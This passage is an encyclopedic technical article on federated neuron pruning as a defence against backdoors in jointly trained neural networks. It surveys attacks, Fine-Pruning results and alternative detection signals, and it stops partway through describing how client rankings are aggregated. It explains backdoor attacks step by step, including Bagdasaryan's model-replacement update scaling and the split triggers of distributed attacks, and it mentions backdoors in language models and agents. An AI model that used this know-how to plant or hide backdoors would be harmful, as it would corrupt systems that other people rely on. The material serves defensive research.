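# Federated neuron pruning: removing backdoors from a jointly trained model with client activation reports

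## Federated learning, backdoors and pruning with clean data

Federated neuron pruning is a method for removing a backdoor, or hidden malicious behaviour, from a neural network that many parties trained together without pooling their data. After training, the parties report which neurons stay mostly inactive on their own data. A central server deletes the least active ones, then sets unusually large weights to zero. The method adapts an older defence meant for a model with a single owner, and most of the changes follow from how federated learning divides data and trust among the parties.

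### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data that people may not want to upload, such as the photographs and typed messages on a phone. Each participating device is a client, and a server coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client runs some passes of ordinary gradient descent over its own examples, which leaves it with slightly different weights, and sends those weights back. The server then takes a weighted average:

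$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ stands for all the weights of the new global model, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ for client $k$'s version after local training, $n_k$ for the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ for the total. Each client's version counts in proportion to the number of examples the client holds.

Averaging two separately trained networks can produce one far worse than either, but McMahan and colleagues found that the result depends on the starting weights. The average of two digit classifiers performed poorly when they started from different random weights, but did better than either classifier on the full training set when they started from the same weights. In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same global model. The method also reduces communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes,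 it reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, while conventional training that communicated after every small batch needed 99,000.

Many later papers write the same rule in terms of changes to the weights. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, the preprint that proposed federated neuron pruning, use a simplified form with $N$ clients, all of which hold equally many examples and take part in every round:

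$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta w_{t+1}^{i}$$

The equal weighting has a security reason as well: otherwise an attacker could gain influence simply by claiming a large dataset.

The server never sees the clients' training examples. Because a client's update can also leak information about its data, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this also prevents the server from detecting a malicious update or identifying who sent it. Without secure aggregation, the server can look for outliers, but honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates.

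### Simulating clients with different data

One person's photographs are a poor sample of everyone's. Such data is usually called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). Researchers rarely have real client data, so they simulate it by dividing a public dataset unevenly.

One way to skew the data is to give each client only $K$ of the classes, with a smaller $K$ producing a stronger skew. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images of handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients held only two digits. Wu, Yang and colleagues spread MNIST over ten clients with three, five or seven labels each in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the later conference version of the pruning proposal.

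The other way draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the draws are. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) explain that clients approach the same mix of classes as $\alpha$ grows without bound, and that each client holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and found that skew lowers accuracy even without an attack or pruning. Plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed setting, and a modified server step raised that to 76.9%.

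Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, so each of ten equal classes gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full $\alpha$ and describes 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that two random images from one client share a class is about 70% under the first convention and 25% under the second, compared with 10% if all clients held the same balanced mix.

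### Backdoors and the two numbers that measure them

A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen label whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, without changing its answers to other inputs. In the running example of Wu and colleagues, a malicious client copies an image of the digit 9, changes between one and nine pixels, and labels the altered copy as a 1. It trains on both the originals and the altered copies, so the network learns to respond to the changed pixels while still classifying ordinary digits correctly. Once the global model has learned this behaviour, it too classifies a 9 with the altered pixels as a 1.

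Unaltered images can trigger some backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted one that made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and any photograph of such a car triggers it. The pruning literature mostly covers triggers that are added pixel patterns.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the attacker's label. Careful researchers exclude test images that already belong to the target class, as *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does, because classifying a triggered image of a 1 as a 1 is no evidence of a backdoor. If these images are included, the attack success rate is above zero even for a model without a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report 10% for an attack that failed completely, which is the proportion of birds, the target class,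 in the data.

A server that tests the global model on ordinary images measures only clean accuracy. A successful backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, so the test doesn't reveal it.

### How one client's update survives averaging

An attacker who only trains on marked images and submits the result achieves little. With ten equally weighted clients, only a tenth of the attacker's change reaches the global model, and further training by honest clients soon removes it.

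Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how to get around this with an attack that they named model replacement. The attacker first trains a backdoored model $X$ at home, and it wants the next global model to equal $X$. It therefore solves the averaging formula for its own submission. In the simplified notation above, this gives

$$w_{t+1}^{m} = N\,(X - w_t) + w_t - \sum_{i \neq m}\left(w_{t+1}^{i} - w_t\right)$$

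where $m$ is the malicious client. Near the end of training the honest clients make small changes in differing directions, which roughly cancel, so the attacker can ignore the last sum. What remains is an instruction to multiply the desired change by the number of clients. Suppose that the attacker wants one weight to rise by 0.2 and there are ten clients. It submits a rise of 2.0, the server divides by ten, and the global weight rises by 0.2.

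In their CIFAR-10 experiment, ten of the 100 participants took part in each round. A single attacker used a scaling factor of 100 in one round, and the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% with no effect on its main task. The backdoor accuracy then declined gradually as honest training continued. When the attack was repeated, controlling 1% of the participants was as effective as ordinary data poisoning with 20%.

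The assumption that honest changes cancel holds only approximately. Wu and colleagues found that it failed in their training runs, and they replaced $N$ with an adjustable factor between 1 and $N$. The attack needed a larger factor when the clients' data were more alike.

Scaling makes a malicious update much larger than the other clients' updates, which makes it detectable. The usual safeguard, described in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), is norm-bounding, in which the server limits the size of every client's update so that none can dominate the average. This limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already described an attacker who scales the update only as far as such a limit allows.

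An attacker who controls several clients can also divide the trigger among them. In the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues, four malicious clients each train on only one piece of a pixel pattern, but the global model responds when the attacker later presents the whole pattern. On MNIST, the divided trigger still succeeded 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for a single attacker using the whole trigger.

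That comparison was uneven, because the four clients inserted their pieces in four separate rounds, while the single attacker acted once. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reran it with the number of attackers held fixed, in 875 federated training runs, and concluded that most of the reported advantage came from having more attackers. Adding attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Dividing the trigger among the same number of attackers had effects ranging from a 16.5-point loss to an 18.5-point gain, depending largely on how the pieces were laid out. They also found that the pieces tend to work alone, with the best single piece typically achieving 86% of the full trigger's success rate. A defence that appears to work against the full trigger may therefore leave individual pieces working, which matters here because Wu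 and colleagues chose the distributed attack for their CIFAR-10 tests.

### Fine-Pruning, the single-owner version

The idea of fighting backdoors by pruning comes from a simpler setting. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network, pays an outside firm to do it, and gets back a model that may contain a backdoor. The user's one important asset is a set of clean, labelled examples that the firm never touched.

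Their defence depends on how strongly each neuron responds to those examples. In image networks the relevant unit is usually a channel. A convolutional layer slides a number of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for every position, which is its output channel. Wu and colleagues, who use the same unit, add up the numbers in the grid for one image and then average over all $n$ images:

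$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{i,j}$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the response of channel $i$ to image $j$. A filter that detects something common in the data has a high average. One that detects nothing in the data stays near zero, because the usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input. Dividing by the size of the grid would not change the order of the channels, since all the grids in a layer are equally large.

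Fine-Pruning is based on the premise that a trained network has spare capacity and that the backdoor tends to occupy channels that are inactive on clean inputs.

1. The owner runs the clean examples through the network and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues chose that layer because pruning there affects the network's behaviour more than pruning earlier layers does.
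2. The owner removes channels one at a time, beginning with the quietest, and measures clean accuracy after each removal.
3. When clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, the pruning stops.
4. The owner fine-tunes what is left, which means training it briefly on clean data at a low learning rate.

Liu and colleagues found that pruning consistently went through three phases. The first channels removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. Attack success then dropped sharply as pruning reached channels that only the trigger activated. This happened after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been removed, depending on the network. Finally, pruning removed channels that the network needed for clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell. The model's owner does not know the trigger, so she can measure only clean accuracy and must hope that pruning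 disables the backdoor before that accuracy falls.

They tested the defence on three attacks. A pair of sunglasses made a face recogniser identify the wearer as a chosen person, a burst of noise made a speech recogniser label a spoken digit as the next digit up, and a sticky note on a road sign made a detector misclassify the sign. The table gives each attack's success rate, with clean accuracy in the last column.

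| Attack | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy before and after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The pruning-alone figures come from a test that stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, and the undefended rates in that test were about one percentage point lower for faces and signs. The traffic-sign row uses a different measure of success because that attacker wanted any wrong answer. Liu and colleagues defined success there as the proportional loss of accuracy on marked signs, so every ordinary mistake on a marked sign raises the attacker's success rate.

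Fine-tuning alone gives weak results because gradient descent adjusts a neuron's weights only when some training input activates the neuron. If a backdoor sits in channels that clean images never activate, fine-tuning on clean images leaves it unchanged. Pruning removes those channels, and fine-tuning then recovers the accuracy lost to pruning.

These results are from 2018 and cover three convolutional networks of that time. Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence carried over to other architectures. They also showed in the same paper that an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into channels that clean inputs activate.

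### No trustworthy clean data on the server

A federated server cannot run Fine-Pruning unchanged, because the method needs clean inputs that represent the whole task, and those inputs are on the clients. The server may have a small labelled validation set, or no data at all. It could ask the clients to measure activations, but the attackers are also clients and can send false measurements that protect the backdoor's channels. An honest client's measurements can also be misleading if its data cover only a few classes.

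Wu, Yang, Zhu and Mitra divide the pruning work between the clients and the server, first in the 2020 preprint and then in the 2022 version published at ICDCS, a distributed computing conference. When training ends, every client receives the same global model, so the server can combine their reports on each channel. Each client measures average activations on its own data, then sends the server a ranking of the channels or a set of keep-or-prune votes. It does not send the raw averages because they might reveal something about the data and would let one attacker distort the total with a single huge number. The server merges the reports into one pruning order and prunes the last convolutional layer for as long as accuracy on its validation set holds up. If it has no adequate validation set, it sends the order to the clients and asks them to report accuracy at different pruning rates. Some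 further rounds of joint training may follow, and finally the server zeroes extreme weights. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, test this defence under the name FedMV and class it with methods that try to repair a global model rather than those that screen the updates going into it.

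## Are backdoor neurons the dormant ones?

Activation pruning removes a backdoor only if the neurons that carry it are also dormant on clean data. A defender can measure how active a neuron is, but not whether it carries the backdoor.

### Two definitions and the premise that joins them

Liu and colleagues call a neuron dormant when its output is zero and active when its output is positive. That definition covers a single input, but pruning needs a score over a whole dataset, so in practice a dormant neuron is one whose average activation on clean data is low compared with the others in its layer. The term is relative, since every layer has a least active channel, even a layer that needs all its channels. It also depends on the images, so a channel that detects closed loops looks dormant on a dataset of only 1s and 7s.

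A backdoor neuron is one whose output carries the trigger's effect to the attacker's label. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, turned this idea into a measurement. They define the backdoor loss of a network $F$ as

$$L_{bd}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[D_{CE}(y,\, F(\delta(x)))\big]$$

where $\delta$ adds the trigger to an image $x$, $y$ is the image's true label, and $D_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. A backdoored network has a high backdoor loss because it gives triggered images the attacker's label. The sensitivity of channel $k$ in layer $l$ is the amount by which removing that one channel lowers the loss:

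$$\alpha(F,l,k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-(l,k)})$$

A channel counts as a backdoor neuron if its sensitivity exceeds a threshold $\tau$. This definition does not use clean activation. Researchers who plant their own backdoor can compute sensitivity because they have the trigger, but a server that only suspects a backdoor cannot.

Activation pruning assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean data. Liu and colleagues took this assumption from experiments by Gu and colleagues, who found that triggered inputs activate neurons that clean inputs leave dormant. Liu and colleagues then saw the same pattern in their own face and speech recognisers. How attackers train gives some reason to expect it. The malicious client trains on both marked and unmarked images, so it needs a backdoor that doesn't affect the unmarked ones. A channel that is inactive on clean images causes no errors on them,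 even if it strongly favours the attacker's label when the mark activates it.

The training objective doesn't require backdoor neurons to be dormant on clean images, though. A channel whose activation is around 2 on clean images and around 10 on triggered ones can also implement the backdoor, provided that later layers react only to the excess. Both kinds of channel give low error on the attacker's training data. Dormancy is therefore a pattern that researchers have observed in some networks. For pruning to work, the pattern has to hold fairly exactly, with the backdoor neurons coming earlier in the pruning order than the neurons the model cannot do without.

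The converse of the premise is false: as the first phase of Fine-Pruning showed, many dormant neurons have nothing to do with any backdoor.

### Separate, shared and spread-out backdoors

If the backdoor has its own channels, which clean images hardly activate, pruning disables the attack without reducing clean accuracy, as long as it continues far enough to remove those channels. Liu and colleagues describe this arrangement in their three-phase account.

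If the backdoor shares channels with ordinary classification, those channels have high clean activation and come late in the pruning order. Clean accuracy starts to fall before pruning reaches them, so the server stops and the backdoor survives. Continuing would remove the backdoor along with the features the model uses to tell digits apart.

A backdoor can also spread thinly over many channels. Suppose that on triggered images the attacker's label outscores the true one by 5 points, and that ten channels each add 1 point to that lead. The attack fails only when more than five of them are removed, so pruning stops it only if at least six are quiet enough to prune. Wu and colleagues suspected something like this in their larger networks, where redundant backdoor neurons "can dominate through numbers". They offered this to explain why zeroing extreme weights did poorly without pruning, but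 they did not measure the spread directly.

Zheng and colleagues formally assume that, for some threshold, the infected network contains at least one backdoor neuron. They describe this as a prerequisite for every pruning-based defence. The assumption is harder to rely on when the backdoor is spread thinly across many channels, because each channel's sensitivity is then small, and a threshold low enough to include them all may also include harmless channels.

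### Pruning alone on handwritten digits

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct federated test of the premise, measuring attack success after pruning and before any other repair. They trained on MNIST with ten clients, each holding three of the ten digits, and pruned the second convolutional layer, which has 50 channels. The attacker chose one digit to misclassify and one label to give it. The researchers tested 18 pairs of digit and label, nine that turned a 9 into another digit and nine that turned another digit into a 9. Before pruning, every attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of triggered images.

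They tested both kinds of client report, rankings and keep-or-prune votes. Pruning stopped when clean accuracy fell by more than one percentage point between two tests. The table gives the attack success rate after pruning, in per cent.

| Other digit $d$ | 9 read as $d$, ranking | 9 read as $d$, voting | $d$ read as 9, ranking | $d$ read as 9, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
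| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 100 | 99.9 | 99 | 100 |
| 7 | 98 | 99.2 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |

Ranking brought attack success below 10% in 5 of the 18 cases, and voting did so in 7. Attack success averaged about 72% with ranking and 61% with voting, but every individual result was either below 7% or above 97%. This suggests that the backdoor in this small network depends on a few channels, and that the attack keeps working unless pruning removes them.

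Wu and colleagues also report in the preprint that pruning removed between 30 and 40 channels in every case, and that more than 30 of the 50 could be removed without affecting clean accuracy or the attack. Well over half of the layer was therefore dispensable, which strongly supports the premise that it has spare capacity. But the premise that the backdoor is in the dormant channels held in a minority of the cases.

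Their pruning curves for two attacks show the difference. When the attacker wanted a 9 read as a 2, attack success collapsed while clean accuracy was still high, so pruning until the first real loss of accuracy removed the backdoor. When the attacker wanted a 9 read as a 0, clean accuracy fell first, and the attack still worked on every triggered image when the server stopped pruning. The 9-to-1 attack behaved like the 9-to-2 attack, and the 9-to-5 attack behaved like the 9-to-0 attack.

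According to Wu and colleagues, the target label matters because some of the channels that support the backdoor are also essential for classifying ordinary images. The last convolutional layer passes its channels to fully connected layers, which add up evidence for each digit. If the network already has a channel that strongly raises the score for 0, the easiest way to make a 9 with the trigger look like a 0 may be for the trigger to activate that channel. Pruning cannot remove that channel because it is essential for recognizing real zeros. Another target label may have no such channel, or its evidence may be spread over many channels, and the network then uses an idle channel for the trigger.

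This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is the pruning curves it is meant to explain. A backdoor channel could also survive pruning because it is moderately active on clean inputs, even if it doesn't help classify them. Removing only the suspected channel and measuring clean accuracy would distinguish the two explanations.

The target label alone doesn't explain when pruning works either. With the target fixed at 9, pruning removed the backdoor for images of 0 and 5 but failed for images of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, so the source digit also matters. Swapping the source and target can change the result too. Pruning removed the backdoor that made the model read a 5 as a 9, but not the one that made it read a 9 as a 5.

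Ranking and voting gave opposite results in two cases. When the backdoor made the model read a 1 as a 9, both schemes removed 38 channels, but the attack success rate was 99.9% after ranking and 0.3% after voting. When it made the model read a 9 as a 4, ranking removed 34 channels and left the backdoor fully working, while voting removed 35 and cut the success rate to 0.5%. Voting also kept slightly higher clean accuracy in both cases. The channels that carried these backdoors must have been close to the boundary between pruned and kept, where a small change in the order decides whether a channel is removed.

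The server sees none of this. Ranking-based pruning removed 36 channels from the model that read a marked 9 as a 2, and 35 from the model that read it as a 0. Clean accuracy ended at 96.5% in one and 96.2% in the other. A server without triggered images has only these numbers, and they are nearly identical for the two models, even though attack success was 0.1% in one and 100% in the other. The server can't just prune further to be safe, because it can't tell how much pruning is enough. When the attacker made the model read a marked 3 as a 9, ranking-based pruning cut clean accuracy from 97.2% to 90.6%, and the backdoor still worked every time.

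### Clothing images, colour photographs and larger triggers

Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Wu and colleagues used ten clients, one of them an attacker, and gave each client three classes. The attacker used a single-pixel trigger to make the model misclassify class 9 images as each of the other nine classes in turn. Pruning alone cut average attack success from 99.7% to 23.6%. Success was 12% or lower for seven of the nine target classes, but attacks aimed at classes 6 and 8 still succeeded 93.6% and 87.7% of the time.

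That is much better than the digit results, and heavier pruning may be part of the reason. Clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points on average, from 88.1% to 82.8%, compared with about 2.6 points for ranking on the digits. Heavier pruning removes more channels, whether or not they are dormant in any useful sense.

In the distributed attack on CIFAR-10, four of the ten clients were malicious, and they marked pictures of trucks. Average attack success fell from 87.6% to 46.6%. Four targets (cat, deer, dog and ship) ended at 12% or below. Automobile, frog and horse stayed above 82%, and automobile did not fall at all. Airplane and bird ended at 59.9% and 73.3%, middling results that never appeared on the digits. A trigger learned in pieces might well occupy several channels, and pruning only some of them would produce results like these. Clean accuracy dropped by only half a point, so pruning may also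 have stopped early.

Two features of this test limit what it can show about dormancy. Four of the ten reports came from attackers, and those reports can raise a backdoor channel's place in the order regardless of the activations honest clients observe. It is also unclear which network was tested. The conference paper names VGG11, a standard image network with eight convolutional layers, but the preprint gives the same figures for a network with four convolutional layers.

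Wu and colleagues also went back to the digits to test triggers of different sizes. They varied the number of altered pixels in attacks that all aimed to make the model read a 9 as a 1.

| Pixels in the trigger | Channels pruned | Clean accuracy before and after pruning | Attack success before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 98.5%, 97.3% | 99.9%, 98.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 98.5%, 96.6% | 100%, 100% |
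| 5 | 34 | 98.4%, 97.0% | 100%, 100% |
| 7 | 30 | 98.5%, 96.2% | 100%, 96.9% |
| 9 | 30 | 98.4%, 97.6% | 99.8%, 2.3% |

Pruning removed only the nine-pixel backdoor, the largest of the five, and reduced accuracy least in that case. This single success is weak evidence that a large pattern gets its own channel, and the four smaller sizes show no trend in that direction.

The table is harder to reconcile with the idea that the pair of labels decides the outcome. In the 18-case experiment, pruning under both schemes removed the backdoor that turned a 9 into a 1. Here, on a network of the same size, backdoors with the same pair of labels survived for four triggers out of five. Pruning removed 37 to 39 channels in the earlier experiment and 22 to 34 in this one, so a different stopping point probably explains part of the gap. Random starting weights and the assignment of digits to clients could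 explain more of it. Wu and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no spread over repeated runs, so their results don't show how often a given attack would use channels that pruning can remove.

### Other signs of a backdoor neuron

Low activation on clean images is easy to measure, but it is only one possible sign of a backdoor neuron. Zheng and colleagues look at a channel's pre-activations, the values it produces before ReLU is applied. They take the channel's largest pre-activation for each image and plot the distribution over many images. Clean and triggered images give nearly the same bell-shaped curve in a typical harmless channel, but in a backdoor channel the triggered images form a second hump away from the first. ReLU can hide part of this difference by setting negative values to zero.

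They derive two tests from this observation. One computes the differential entropy of a channel's standardised pre-activations, which measures how spread out their distribution is. Among distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a low value indicates a second hump or a long tail. The test can't be used in federated learning because it needs the poisoned training images to produce the second hump, and only the malicious client has them. It would also be less reliable when clients hold different classes, since a channel that responds only to zeros also produces two humps when some images are zeros.

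The other test needs only clean images and a network with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel and keeps a running record of its mean and variance during training. If triggered images took part in training, the record mixes them with clean ones. The defender computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the channel on clean images, and compares them with the recorded $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ through the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

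$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered images, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and one training image in ten has the trigger. Batch normalisation records a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the divergence is 0.28. A channel that responds the same way to both kinds of image scores zero. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues prune the channels that score more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. Ten clean images were enough against three of the attacks they tried.

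A client could compute this divergence on its own data and report it, but when clients' data are non-IID, the divergence doesn't reliably distinguish backdoor channels from honest ones. Suppose an honest channel detects zeros, with a mean of 5 on zeros and 0 on everything else, and zeros make up a tenth of the training images. A client with no zeros would find a divergence of 0.28, the same as the backdoor channel above. The recorded statistics also come from the clients' updates, so an attacker has some influence over the figures used to detect the attack.

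In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights and biases. This Wu is not the author of the federated method. They multiply each neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias, the constant it adds to its input, by $1+\xi$. Then they search for the small values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that reduce accuracy on clean images the most. Under the same limit on the changes, backdoored networks lost accuracy more easily than a clean one. They gave the attacker's label to most of the images they misclassified, although no image contained a trigger.

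Their explanation assumes dormancy: a backdoor neuron has an output near zero on clean images, and the perturbation activates it. A small perturbation can do this only if the neuron's weighted input and bias nearly cancel. If the weighted input is 5 and the bias is −5, the output is 0, and raising the input by 20% while shrinking the bias by 20% gives 6 − 4 = 2. If the weighted input is 0.1 and the bias is 0, the same changes raise the output only from 0.1 to 0.12. Sensitivity to perturbation can therefore distinguish channels whose input and bias nearly cancel from channels that simply receive little input, which average activation cannot do.

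The defence then learns a mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, by solving

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the sensitivity above) sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to perturbation. The method then prunes neurons whose final mask value is below a threshold. Only 500 clean images were enough to learn the mask because a ResNet-18, a common image network, has just 4,810 neurons, compared with about 11 million weights.

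Clients could run this optimisation locally and send their masks as votes. This would take far more computation than recording averages, and each client would protect only the neurons that its own classes need. Perturbing a backdoor neuron also pushes images towards the attacker's label, so a client whose images mostly have that label already would see little damage. Wu and Wang, and Zheng and colleagues, tested their methods on models with a single owner, so these points about a federated version are predictions.

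Zheng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 shows how much the choice of sign can matter. Each entry is the attack success rate in per cent, and each defender had 500 clean images.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues, batch-normalisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, one target label | 100 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Small patch, each class moved to the next | 93.9 | 66.8 | 86.2 | 0.7 |
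| Patch with correct labels left in place | 98.8 | 99.4 | 11.8 | 7.0 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 99.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Faint overlay on the whole image | 99.6 | 90.9 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Added reflection | 98.4 | 76.0 | 27.0 | 6.5 |
| Pattern that differs from image to image | 97.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 0.6 |

Fine-Pruning, which relies on dormancy, worked well against two of the seven attacks but left four with success rates above 65%, even after fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, it left five of seven above 86%. These figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, and a conflicting result is a reason not to rely on any single one. Wu and Wang also tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. Both groups included an attack that leaves the correct labels in place, and Fine-Pruning cut its success rate to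 3.4% in Wu and Wang's test, while Zheng and colleagues report 99.4%. Still, both groups found attacks that Fine-Pruning handled badly, including the faint overlay, which kept a 65% success rate in Wu and Wang's test.

The server could also look for backdoor neurons by how much their weights change during training, which requires no data at the server because clients already send their updates. Honest clients would send almost no change for a channel that only the trigger activates, for the same reason that fine-tuning alone leaves dormant channels unchanged. Under secure aggregation, however, the server would see only the total update, and a scaled malicious update may dominate exactly those weights. Small weight changes are also a measure of dormancy, through gradients, so this method would miss a backdoor on channels that clean images use. This argument follows from how gradients work,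 and none of the experiments above tests it.

### Low averages in networks without ReLU

With ReLU, a channel's outputs are never negative, so an average of zero means that the channel was inactive on every image. This doesn't hold for activation functions that can be negative, such as tanh, whose outputs range from −1 to 1. A tanh neuron that outputs 0.9 on half of the images and −0.9 on the other half has an average of zero, yet it may be the most informative neuron in the layer. A neuron that outputs −0.9 on every image would rank as the least active and be pruned first.

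GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is a milder case because its outputs never fall below about −0.17. A neuron can still average close to zero if it outputs −0.17 on nine images in ten and 1.5 on the tenth, as a neuron that detects one class would.

The same mistake is possible in a ReLU network. Wu and colleagues' preprint describes a channel's score as the sum of the convolutional layer's outputs, while the formula in the conference paper applies the activation function first. Software often treats the convolution and the ReLU as separate steps, so a client could sum the outputs before the ReLU and rank channels by signed values.

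Averaging absolute values or squares would fix the sign problem, because positive and negative outputs could no longer cancel. But a neuron that gives the same large value on every image would count as highly active, even though its output carries no information about the image. Measuring the variance over images avoids this. Pruning should then replace a neuron's output with its average instead of zero, because zeroing a constant neuron shifts everything downstream. Testing the premise on networks without ReLU therefore requires a new definition of "dormant".

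### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, have no channels of the kind that Wu and colleagues pruned. The nearest equivalents are the hidden neurons in the small fully connected network inside each transformer block. The clearest recent test on transformers contradicts the premise that backdoor neurons are dormant. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports that Fine-Pruning across all 12 blocks of a vision transformer left an attack working on 92.5% to 100% of triggered images, because the backdoor neurons were among the most active in their layers on clean inputs. Heavier pruning mainly reduced clean accuracy. That backdoor did not come from ordinary training on poisoned images, so the result shows that backdoor neurons can be highly active, but not whether they usually are after ordinary training.

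Other work on transformers has moved away from activation as the pruning criterion. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared several criteria for pruning language models without knowledge of the trigger. Gradient-based pruning did best against triggers that consist of a grammatical structure, lowering attack success while keeping clean accuracy. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tried pruning vision transformers on the hypothesis that a backdoor occupies particular dimensions of the vectors passed between blocks, but left open which components to prune. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) notes that, in language-model agents, a neuron's small effect on benign predictions makes it a candidate for pruning but does not establish that pruning it will remove the backdoor.

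In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They then tested a selection of defences in more than 3,000 experiments, and many did worse on a vision transformer than on convolutional networks. One defence cut attack success on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on a convolutional network but only to about 51% on the transformer. They did not test Fine-Pruning, although it is one of the three most common baselines. None of these studies repeats on a transformer the test that Wu and colleagues ran on digits, in which clients rank the neurons of a jointly trained model and researchers measure the attack after pruning but before any other repair.

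## How client reports become one pruning order

Pruning helps only if the backdoor's neurons come early in the pruning order. The server has to build that order from client reports it cannot check, and some may come from attackers who want the backdoor's neurons to come last.

### From activations to one order

After training, Wu and colleagues have each client sort the layer's neurons by average activation and report the result as a ranking or a set of votes. The server averages the reports into one score per neuron and prunes neurons in order of score, measuring accuracy as it goes.

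Suppose that the layer has $P$ neurons and that $N$ clients report. In rank-aggregation pruning, client $n$ gives neuron $i$ a rank $R_{i,n}$ between 1, for the least active neuron, and $P$, for the most active. The neuron's score is its mean rank:

$$\bar R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}$$

In majority-vote pruning, the server first announces a pruning rate $p$. Each client votes 0 (prune) for the $pP$ neurons that are least active on its data and 1 (keep) for the others. The score is the share of keep votes:

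$$\bar V_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} V_{i,n}, \qquad V_{i,n}\in\{0,1\}$$

Under both rules a low score means that the neuron goes early.

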